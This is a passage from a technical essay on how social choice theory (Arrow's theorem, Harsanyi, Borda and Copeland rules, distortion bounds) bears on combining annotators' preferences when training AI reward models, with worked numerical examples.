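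One reason to want independence in a reward model is that the other answers in the data are an accident of sampling. But when person 1 moves B below C and D, this is some evidence that they now dislike B more strongly, and independence prevents the developer from using it. The evidence is weak, though, as the three-group example shows. The Borda count picked B in both cases, including the one in which A was much better on average.

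Relaxing a different condition helps less. For instance, one can require strict collective preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows has a group of oligarchs, each of whom can veto any strict collective preference.

### Whether ratings escape the theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so people often suggest that a developer can avoid it by collecting ratings. This is partly right. When answers are ordered by median rating, people's opinions of C can't affect the order of A and B, because each answer's median depends only on its own ratings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a voting system on this idea in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median ratings satisfy all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for ratings, when the number of people is odd. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem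 did not cover this kind of voting.

The difficulty with ratings is that a 4 must mean the same thing whoever gives it. If three people rate A as 6, 4 and 2, and B as 5, 3 and 7, the medians are 4 for A and 5 for B, so B wins. But if the second person is two points harsher than the others, their 4 and 3 correspond to a 6 and a 5 from anyone else. Correcting for this raises A's median to 6 and leaves B's at 5, so A wins. Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, ratings contain no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

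Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility holds even if ratings are cardinal, with equal steps on each person's own scale, as long as one person's utilities can't be compared with another's.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument for this. Suppose someone's utilities for A and B are 7 and 3. Cardinal utilities have an arbitrary unit and zero point, so we may multiply both by 0.25 and add 49.25, which turns them into 51 and 50. We could just as well turn them into 100 and 0. In general, to turn utilities $u$ and $v$ into any other two numbers $u'$ and $v'$ in the same order, we use

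$$a = \frac{v' - u'}{v - u}, \qquad b = u' - au,$$

and replace every utility $x$ with $ax + b$. If the rule may look only at A and B, each person contributes two numbers, and the free choice of unit and zero point uses up both. All that remains is which is larger. The gap between A and B only means something next to another gap, such as the one between B and C, and independence forbids looking at C.

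A developer who gives up independence can use that information, for example by stretching each person's ratings to run from 0 to 100. But then adding one terrible answer shrinks the gaps between the other answers in the ratings of anyone who hates it.

### What each kind of comparability permits

Interpersonal comparability does lift the impossibility, and it comes in several kinds. The table follows Blackorby and Bossert and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, which draw on theorems by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, by Kevin Roberts, and others. For each assumption, the middle column lists the changes to people's utilities that lose no information. A rule is permissible only if these changes never affect its result.

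| What we can compare between people | Harmless changes | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with ordinal utilities | A separate increasing function for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Nothing, with cardinal utilities | A separate unit and zero point for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Levels | One increasing function for everyone | Favouring the worst-off, or the median |
| Differences | One unit for everyone, separate zero points | The sum or average of utilities |
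| Levels and differences | One unit and one zero point for everyone | Both the average and the worst-off |
| Which side of a fixed line each person is on | A separate increasing function for each person that keeps the line in place | Counting the people below the line |
| Levels, differences and ratios | One unit for everyone, with a fixed zero | A sum that gives extra weight to people with low utility |

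The simplest rule that favours the worst-off is maximin, which scores each answer by its utility for the person who likes it least. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing utilities for the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

Comparing averages requires only that every group's utilities use the same unit. Maximin also requires a common zero point, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-off must account for harsh and lenient raters. In case 2 of the three-group example, A has utilities of 10, 8 and 8 for the three groups, B has 1, 10 and 9, and C has 0, 9 and 10. A wins under both rules because it has the highest average and the highest minimum, 8. Subtracting 8 from all of group 2's utilities lowers every answer's average by the same 2.8 points, so A still has the highest average. But A's lowest utility is now 0 and B's is 1, so B wins under maximin.

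When both levels and differences of utility are comparable across people, there are few reasonable rules. Suppose that a rule treats everyone alike, counts any change that helps someone and hurts nobody as an improvement, has a minimal concern for equality, and ignores people who are indifferent. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that for three or more people, such a rule is either leximin or agrees with the sum of utilities except possibly when sums are tied. Many people would want a rule in between, which gives the badly off extra weight but not absolute priority. That requires the information in the last row of the table, and it is hard to imagine annotators supplying it. Roberts (2006) likewise argues that even when we can compare levels and differences, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about how utility is distributed.

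### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

John Harsanyi reached the sum of utilities in 1955 by a different route, using lotteries. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, and that the collective preference does too. He added one link between them, called Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preference is indifferent as well. It follows that collective utility has the form

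$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c,$$

where the $u$'s are individual utilities, the $w$'s are fixed weights and $c$ is a constant.

By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility are equally good collectively, so $W$ depends only on the individual expected utilities. If we toss a coin to decide between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and so is $W$. With other odds, both are averages weighted by those odds. $W$ must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

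The main objection, which Sen raised and John Weymark later developed, is that Harsanyi's theorem is not yet an argument for maximising total well-being. Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices between lotteries, and nothing in the theorem shows that they measure how well off anyone is. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If we double someone's utilities and halve their weight, the collective preference stays the same, so "equal weights" means nothing until we have a common unit. In case 2, the theorem is compatible with choosing either A or B. Weighting the groups by size selects A, but the same weights select B if we replace group 2's utilities with the equivalent ones from case 1. We would then have to cut group 2's weight to a fifth to restore the original collective preference exactly.

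In 1967, Peter Diamond separately objected to the assumption that collective preferences should follow expected utility theory. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally. The sum of utilities is the same whether we toss a coin or give the kidney to the first patient, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

The doubt about well-being matters less to a developer, who is choosing between lotteries anyway, but the question of weights doesn't go away.

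### What group reward scores can support

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi to justify taking a weighted sum of people's Bradley–Terry utilities. This needs an assumption that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply, because his utilities come from choices between lotteries, while Bradley–Terry utilities come from how consistently people choose. The spelling mistake example showed how much the two can differ.

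Summing the groups' scores also requires a common unit. Suppose 95% of the choices in one group favour A over B, and 75% of the choices in an equally large group favour B over A. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 2.9 and 1.1, so the sum favours A. But the unit of each group's scores is the typical size of its own errors. If the second group's gap is smaller only because its members were more tired or less attentive, the sum gives that group too little influence. Adding Bradley–Terry scores therefore assumes that a typical error corresponds to the same amount of utility in every group.

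Protecting the worst-off group requires still more. The best-known method of this kind is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It learns a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ and trains the language model $\pi$ to do as well as possible for whichever group does worst. Leaving out the penalty for departing from the original model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

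Comparisons determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an additive constant, which can differ for each prompt and group. Averaging over prompts leaves one unknown constant per group. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes no predicted comparison, but it may prevent that group from ever counting as the worst-off.

In this example, two groups compare two answers, A and B. Group 1 prefers A by a gap of 2, which means it chooses A 88% of the time. Group 2 prefers B by a gap of 1 and chooses it 73% of the time. The language model can mix the two answers in any proportion. The table shows the results of three natural ways of setting the zero point.

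| Which score is set to 0 | Group 1's scores for A, B | Group 2's scores for A, B | How often the best model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the two answers | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 50% |
| The worse answer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 33% |
| The better answer | 0, −2 | −1, 0 | 67% |

All three sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, so no further comparisons could tell us which is right. If the developer doesn't choose a zero point, details of training such as the network's starting weights will set one. By contrast, maximising the average of the two groups' scores gives A under all three conventions, because the constants cancel.

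Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each person's welfare as the gain over choosing randomly between the two answers. The constants cancel here too, and the result in this example is the 50% in the first row. The convention is clear, but it changes what "worst-off" means. Suppose both answers to a prompt insult group 2 and neither insults group 1. By this measure, group 2 is no worse off than group 1. A developer who wants to protect people from bad answers, and not just from gaining less than others, needs to ask how good the answers are in absolute terms. Even asking only whether each answer is acceptable would give a common reference point, provided that people set the bar for "acceptable" at roughly the same level.

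### Whether Arrow's theorem matters for language models

Arrow's theorem may be less of a threat here than it looks. An and Du note that guarantees in social choice theory typically concern the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed. A rule that fails for some conceivable set of rankings might work well on every set a developer encounters. They also warn that methods that work on realistic data can fail badly when the data change.

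A language model can randomise between answers instead of settling on one. In a random dictatorship, we pick a person at random and give the answer they like best. Nobody is a dictator before the draw, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the method also gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, a single model can produce the same expected utilities as the random dictatorship, or come arbitrarily close.

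But randomising can lower average utility. In the three-group example, a random dictatorship gives A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. Its average utility is 5.8 in case 1, where always giving B would achieve 9.1, and 7.1 in case 2, where always giving A would achieve 8.8. It behaves identically in both cases because it uses only people's first choices. So randomising may be a fair way to share influence, as Diamond's coin toss suggests, but it doesn't replace the missing information about how strong people's preferences are.

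Another argument is that real preferences have structure, so the awkward combinations may never arise. Suppose A, B and C are a short, a medium and a long answer. Each group in the original example has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle and the median person's favourite wins. In this example, that is B. Discussion may also create this structure. In experiments where people debated an issue before voting, the results were consistent with their preferences becoming more single-peaked.

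How far this applies to AI answers is uncertain. Answers differ in tone, accuracy and political slant as well as length, and a person can easily like a long answer best, a short one next and a medium one least, which is the change to group 3 that produced the cycle. Xing found cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes, which suggests that the problem is more than theoretical, although some of those cycles may come from uneven attention rather than disagreement. The structure of the reward model can also cause problems. For reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features, Ge and colleagues found a case in which the model could represent every person's ranking but not the ranking that the majority supported.

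Majority voting can give a bad result even when there are no cycles. The rankings in the three-group example are already single-peaked, yet majority voting still selects B in case 2, where A is far better on average. For a developer who wants high average utility, this is a bigger problem than Arrow's theorem.

The last argument is that different groups can get different answers. If each of the three groups received its favourite, everyone would have a utility of 10 in both cases, and there would be nothing to combine. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Dai and Fleisig (2024) as one of several recent calls to collect preferences by group or individual instead of pooling them anonymously. Giving each group its own answer seems to me a good solution for matters like length and tone, although people within a group may still disagree.

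It doesn't help when one decision affects many people. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their own methods on the allocation of kidneys and donated food, where one person's gain can be another's loss. The same is true of some chatbot answers, such as instructions that could help the user harm somebody else. The developer can learn what each group wants from separate data, but still has to decide how to combine the groups' preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues return to social choice theory for this, as Conitzer and colleagues (2024) had recommended.

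## Check what training makes of pooled answers

Many developers combine groups' preferences without choosing a rule for doing so. They put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it, which then works as a voting rule. The rule depends on the question annotators answer and the loss that training minimises.

### What pooled comparisons can compute

Positional scoring rules add up points for each place in a ranking. In 1975 the mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that they are exactly the rules for electing winners that meet four conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. If two batches of voters have winners in common, the combined vote must elect exactly those winners. Enough copies of a batch with a clear winner must outweigh any other batch. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out positional scoring rules, because they give up independence.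 Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, treats them as one way around the impossibility results.

The Borda count is the only positional scoring rule that a developer who pools comparisons can use. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no other such rule depends only on the share of people who prefer each answer to each other answer.

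The three groups from the earlier example show why plurality voting doesn't qualify. They rank the answers A, B, C (40%), B, C, A (35%) and C, B, A (25%), so A has the most first places. Suppose instead that the rankings were A, B, C (15%), A, C, B (25%) and B, C, A (60%). Every pair would split as before: 60% prefer B to A, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The Borda points would also be the same, but B would have the most first places, with 60%. Someone who sees only the pooled comparisons can't tell these populations apart, so they can't know which answer won the plurality vote.

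### Why a Bradley–Terry fit gives the Borda order

Take one prompt, and let the reward model give each answer any score it likes. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison independently, with probability $D(y)$ of drawing answer $y$, and write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. With unlimited data, training minimises

$$-\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

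At the minimum, a tiny change in one answer's score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z),$$

where a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win. The right side is the actual rate at which $y$ beats a randomly drawn answer. The left side is the rate that the fitted scores predict. So the fit has to get every answer's overall win rate right.

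The left side is also the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, namely

$$f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(t-r(z)\big).$$

An answer with a higher win rate therefore has a higher score. If the developer draws all answers equally often, the win rate is a rescaled Borda count, so the scores follow the Borda order.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the balance between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for evenly sampled comparisons from people who disagree, including when training adds a penalty on large scores. Stanford's chapter also connects direct preference optimisation to the Borda count.

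In the three-group example, B gets 135 Borda points per hundred people, C gets 85 and A gets 80. If we set A's score to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.77 for B and 0.07 for C. The table compares the choices these scores predict with the choices people made.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 68% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% |
| C over A | 60% | 52% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the totals are right. B's two shares add up to 135 in both columns, for example.

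These scores are the same in case 1, where B has the highest average utility, and in case 2, where A does. Suppose the language model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, training raises B to 51%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it raises B to 99.9%, which is a disaster for group 1 in case 2.

### What the Borda count rewards

Each person's preferences give an answer a percentile among all the sampled answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the answer's win rate, or Borda count, is the average of these percentiles. In case 2, group 2's utilities run only from 8 to 10 and group 1's from 0 to 10, but both groups' percentiles are equally spread out. The average therefore gives group 2's mild preferences as much weight per person as group 1's strong ones.

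Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal subsidy for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

Still, giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count tends to produce compromises that few people object to, although Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

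Borda and average utility also agree when people's deviations from an answer's average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, given a mild technical condition. This assumption is plausible when people differ only through random error. It fails for the Pell Grant, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content.

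Under Borda, people can also gain by lying about their preferences. In the earlier four-answer table, person 1 made A win by moving B from second place to last, and no one could tell from the data whether that ranking was sincere. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive when a developer trains on their comparisons.

### What uneven sampling changes

The derivation allows some answers to appear more often than others, but an answer's win rate then depends on which opponents are common. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example for another purpose that shows how much this can matter. Answer X has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer Y has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and Z has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, and Y beats Z by 90% to 10%.

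If the developer samples the three answers equally often, Y comes first, with 130 points to X's 120. X has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but Y wins more comparisons against Z. If Z makes up less than a quarter of the sampled answers, X comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

This matters in practice because the language model that writes the answers may express the same idea in dozens of slightly different ways. If Z is easy to paraphrase, Y wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues (2025), which weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases of Z then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. The method still depends on the developer's judgement, because the developer has to choose how to measure the distance between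 answers.

Developers can also compare some pairs more often than they would by drawing each answer independently, so that one answer faces mostly weak opponents, for instance. The fit still balances each answer's predicted and actual wins, but answers now face different mixes of opponents, so the scores might not follow the win rates or the Borda order. In 2020 Noothigattu and colleagues constructed a case with unequal numbers of comparisons where a Bradley–Terry fit contradicts a consistent majority ranking.

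### What each loss recovers

The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that could predict each pair separately would recover the exact share of people who prefer one answer to the other. A model with a single score per answer generally can't, as the table of predictions showed, so the loss determines how the errors are spread across pairs. Squared error on the predicted probabilities is also a proper scoring rule, but it gives less weight to errors on pairs where the model's prediction is close to 0 or 1. It therefore doesn't match each answer's predicted total wins to its actual total, and may not produce the Borda order.

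A developer who wants to keep these decisions separate can train a model that takes both answers as input and predicts the share directly, then apply the Borda count, or another rule that needs only pairwise shares, to its predictions. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest this because it lets the developer change the voting rule without retraining.

Ratings give the developer a different choice, between predicting the mean and predicting the median. Squared error recovers the mean rating, as we saw earlier, while absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the rating, recovers the median. Raising the prediction slightly increases the absolute error for everyone who rated below it and reduces it by the same amount for everyone who rated above it, so the total is lowest when equal numbers of people are on each side.

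Suppose that ratings in the three-group example equal the utilities. In case 2, A has the highest mean, so it ranks first under squared error, which fits the mean. Absolute error fits the median, and the medians for A, B and C are 8, 9 and 9, so A ranks last. Group 1 rates B at 1 and C at 0, but the medians would be the same if it had rated both at 7. In case 1, the medians are 0, 9 and 5, and B ranks first under both losses.

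The median is useful because a minority that exaggerates can't move it far. But it limits the effect of exaggeration by ignoring most of the information about strength that made ratings attractive.

With pooled comparisons, no choice of loss can tell case 1 from case 2, because both produce the same shares.

Annotators' errors can help show how strongly they prefer an answer, but pooling their choices can still hide which answer is better on average. Suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If 20% of people prefer one answer by 4 points and 80% prefer the other by 0.49 points, the choices split 50–50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Yet the first answer is better by 0.4 points on average. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises unless the probability of choosing an answer is a linear function of the difference in utility.

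Part of the problem is that pooling discards the record of which annotator gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues survey models in which one comparison per annotator is not enough to identify the distribution of preferences in the population, but two are enough if they are kept together, under some assumptions about the distribution's structure.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try a more modest remedy, detecting disagreement. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, after relabelling half of it with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt didn't reveal which criterion applied. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply to a manipulative prompt above a safe one.

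An ordinary reward model did so in 25.1% of cases. One version of the new model did so in 32.1% with its average score, but in only 13.4% with a pessimistic score from the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. So the benefit came from penalising disputed answers, which is sensible for safety but would also penalise information about the Pell Grant.

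### Training on majority labels

Developers often collect several judgements of the same pair, keep the majority's choice and discard the split as noise. This changes the voting rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that logarithmic loss on majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The fit still orders answers by total wins, but each pair now contributes a whole win or nothing.

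With X, Y and Z, this puts X first, because X beats both others. If some answer beats every other by a majority, the Copeland rule ranks it first, and if the majorities form a consistent ranking, the rule reproduces it. The Borda count guarantees neither, but it meets Young's condition about combining batches of voters, which the Copeland rule does not. The Copeland rule also treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%, so its scores lose even the limited information about strength that the shares contained.

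For the three groups, Copeland changes nothing about the winner. The table shows what each kind of training selects.

| Data | Loss | Voting rule | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | Logarithmic | Borda count | B | B |
| Majority label for each pair | Logarithmic | Copeland | B | B |
| Ratings | Squared error | Highest mean | B | A |
| Ratings | Absolute error | Highest median | B | B and C tie |

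Xiao and colleagues also suggest why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well despite the theoretical objections. To save money, developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair. The recorded share of annotators who prefer a given response is then always 0 or 100%, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule.

This is true of the labels, but one person's label for each pair is weak evidence of what the population prefers. Suppose we draw a random person from the three groups for each of the three pairs. A majority prefers B to each of the other answers, but B wins both of its comparisons only 45% of the time. A or C wins both of its comparisons 31% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts with different annotators, so it probably averages their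 labels, which brings it back towards the Borda count.

### When the reward model can't represent every ranking

So far, each answer's score could be set independently of the others. An actual reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is what a developer gets by freezing a language model and training only a new last layer. They prove that a large family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can then violate unanimity, which means that the reward model can score one answer lower than another even though everyone prefers the first.

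Here is their construction with specific numbers. Three answers K, L and M have two features each, and each answer has a near-copy.

| Answer | Features | Near-copy | Features of near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2, 1) | K′ | (1.99, 1) |
| L | (1, 1) | L′ | (0.99, 1) |
| M | (0, 0) | M′ | (−0.01, 0.005) |

Two thirds of people rank the answers K, K′, L, L′, M′, M. The others rank them M′, M, L′, L, K′, K, so everyone prefers M′ to M. A weighted sum can produce either ranking, with weights of (1, 4) for the first and (−1, 0) for the second.

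The Bradley–Terry fit, however, has weights of about (0.47, 0). These best fit the disputed comparisons, giving K a score of 0.94, L a score of 0.47 and M a score of 0. M′ gets −0.005. To put M′ above M, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. But that would make the gap between L and M large relative to the gap between K and L, which the loss penalises because a third of people prefer M to L. The fit ranks the unanimous pair wrongly because M′ and M have nearly identical features and are compared only once, while there are many disputed comparisons between answers with very different features.

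The result also contradicts the majority's ranking, which the model could have represented exactly. But a gap of 0.005 would hardly affect the trained language model. The theorem proves only that violations are possible, not that they are common or large.

The unanimity failure comes from fitting one restricted model to everyone's comparisons at once, not from the ordinal data. If each answer could have its own score, the same comparisons would put M′ above M, because the Borda count always respects unanimity. Even with the restricted model, the developer could fit separate weights to each group's rankings and average them. Weighting (1, 4) and (−1, 0) by group size gives about (0.33, 2.67), which puts M′ ahead. An average can't reverse a preference that every set of weights shares. In case 2 of the three-group example, the problem is the ordinal data, so no choice of model class helps. Y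 beats X because of the Borda count, and majority labels fix that without any new questions.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the problem can occur without disagreement. In their example with one annotator and three answers, limiting the size of the weights is enough to make the fit reverse one of the annotator's preferences. They describe the limit as a budget, which fitting allocates to the comparisons that affect the loss most. Disagreement among several people has a similar effect without any explicit limit.

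Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the weights, for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two units. But they build the difficult dataset after fixing the model, so the theorem doesn't rule out choosing a model large enough for a given dataset. For polynomials, the dataset they build has 8 answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10.

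They also find that a weighted sum respects unanimity, under suitable assumptions about the loss, if the differences between the compared answers' features are all equally long and point equally often in every direction. It can still contradict a consistent majority. Real comparisons are far less uniform, but the result suggests that choosing which answers to compare could reduce violations. Hollender and Kraiczy think respecting unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a few principles all favor the same answer much more often than a crowd of annotators does.

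### Enforcing the axioms

Ge and colleagues prove that training a weighted-sum reward model on majority labels makes it follow the majority ranking whenever it can represent one. They also prove that no rule based only on which answer the majority prefers can guarantee unanimity for such models. If the model can give each answer any score, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the Copeland rule both follows the majority ranking and guarantees unanimity.

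Ge and colleagues therefore design a rule that enforces unanimity directly. It allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that come first in at least one of these rankings, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score first. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies both conditions, assuming that a weighted sum can represent each person's ranking.

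Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and let each answer's score differ from the weighted sum by a correction. They then find the smallest total correction needed to satisfy unanimity and follow the majority. If the majorities form cycles, they first remove enough majority preferences to break the cycles. These corrections apply only to answers in the dataset and can't help score new ones, so a second version of the method also penalises comparisons that the weighted sum alone gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting model violated 16.12% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which is a modest gain.

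No reward model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce a cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) separate this limit from the limits of the model's features. A model that predicted every pooled share exactly would reach the lowest possible loss, and they split a reward model's loss above that minimum into two parts. One part arises because the features fail to distinguish some answers, and the other because no set of scores can match the shares that remain.

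Suppose three answers form a cycle, each beating the next by two to one. Whether the features distinguish all three answers or can't tell the first from the third, the best scores are all equal and the average excess loss per comparison is 0.057. The excess is due entirely to the cycle if the features distinguish all three answers, and entirely to the features if they can't tell the first from the third.

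Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. But with unlimited data and free choice of scores, adding features can't raise a model's best possible loss, because the model can ignore the extra ones. The rise in loss at the highest numbers of features therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores as well as the cycles.

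## Bound what ranking-only data can cost

A method that uses only rankings has to recommend the same answer in both cases of the three-group example, so it must sometimes choose wrongly. How much this matters depends on how bad the wrong choice can be. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this, called distortion, in 2006, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed. The measure uses the ratio of the highest average utility that any choice could achieve to the average utility of the method's choice. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, over all the utilities that people might have.

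Always choosing B gives a ratio of 1 in case 1, where B is the best answer, and 8.8/6.15, or about 1.43, in case 2. Always choosing A would be riskier, because the ratio is 1 in case 2 but 9.1/4.0, or about 2.28, in case 1. If these were the only two possibilities, randomising would give the best guarantee. Choosing A 35% of the time and B 65% of the time gives a ratio of 1.24 in both cases.

Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it is meaningful only if zero utility has a fixed meaning, such as the value of a useless answer. Cardinal data alone don't provide that zero point. If we add 10 to every utility in case 2, B still trails A by 2.65 points, but the ratio falls to 18.8/16.15, or 1.16.

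### Bounds for rankings without errors

Without limits on people's utilities, rankings can't guarantee anything about how good the chosen option is, because one person might care about the choice a million times more than everyone else combined and still give a ranking that looks like any other. Researchers therefore usually assume that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. This assumes that utilities can be compared between people, since it gives everyone the same total to spread over the options.

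Under this assumption, choosing B in the three-group example is worst when group 1 cares only about A, group 3 cares only about C, and group 2 is indifferent. A then averages 0.52 and B averages 0.12, a ratio of 4.4.

Anshelevich and colleagues give a simple example with two options. Half of the people prefer A, half prefer B, and the rule picks A. The people who prefer A may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 0.5 for each option, while the others have 0 for A and 1 for B. The average utility is then about 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so picking A loses a factor of 3. Tossing a coin would average 0.5, reducing the loss to a factor of 1.5. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that no rule can guarantee a smaller factor for two options. The optimal rule also randomises when the vote is uneven, picking A 68% of the time if 75% of people prefer it.

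With $m$ options, plurality voting picks one whose average utility is within a factor of $m^2$ of the best. The winner gets at least $1/m$ of the first-place votes, and each of those voters has a utility of at least $1/m$ for it, so its average utility is at least $1/m^2$. No option can average more than 1. No deterministic rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The Borda count has no bound. Suppose half of the people rank four answers A, B, D, C and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. B wins because it averages 2 points per person, while A and C average 1.5. But if everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice and 0 from the rest, B's average utility is 0, while A's and C's are 0.5.

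Randomised rules do much better, although their guarantee still worsens with the square root of $m$. Suppose there are 100 answers and ten equally large groups, each of which ranks a different answer first. Nine groups are indifferent, with a utility of 0.01 for every answer, and the tenth has a utility of 1 for its first choice and 0 for everything else. The tenth group's first choice averages 0.109 and every other answer 0.009. The rankings don't show which group has the strong preference, so a rule can do no better than pick one of the ten first choices at random. This averages 0.019, which is 5.7 times lower than the best answer's average.

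The guarantees are much better if we assume that people and options are points in a space and that people prefer whatever is closer. Under this assumption, a rule that Gkatzelis and colleagues found in 2020 always picks an option whose average distance from people is at most three times the lowest possible. The Copeland rule, which training on majority labels can produce, guarantees a factor of 5. But distances obey the triangle inequality, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this means if one person likes both X and Y, anyone else who likes X must like Y too. That is plausible for politicians on a left–right axis, but much less plausible for chatbot answers.

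### Choices that contain errors

Gölz and colleagues keep utilities unrestricted apart from a range of 0 to 1, and change how people choose instead. Each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so a person with utility function $u$ chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(b\,(u(x)-u(y))\big).$$

The number $b$ measures how reliably choices follow utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

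$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited data. The table gives this factor for several values of $b$. The last two columns apply the same model to the three-group example, with all utilities divided by ten.

| $b$ | Correct choices when one answer is worth 1 and the other 0 | Unavoidable factor | Case 1: share choosing A over B | Case 2: share choosing A over B |
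|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 38% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 26% | 58% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 29% | 51% |
| No errors | 100% | No limit | 40% | 40% |

Without errors, the two cases produce identical comparisons. With errors, most choices favour B in case 1 and A in case 2, which is correct both times. In case 2, groups 2 and 3 only slightly prefer B, so they often choose A by mistake, while group 1 hardly ever chooses B. The errors give group 1's strong preference more weight.

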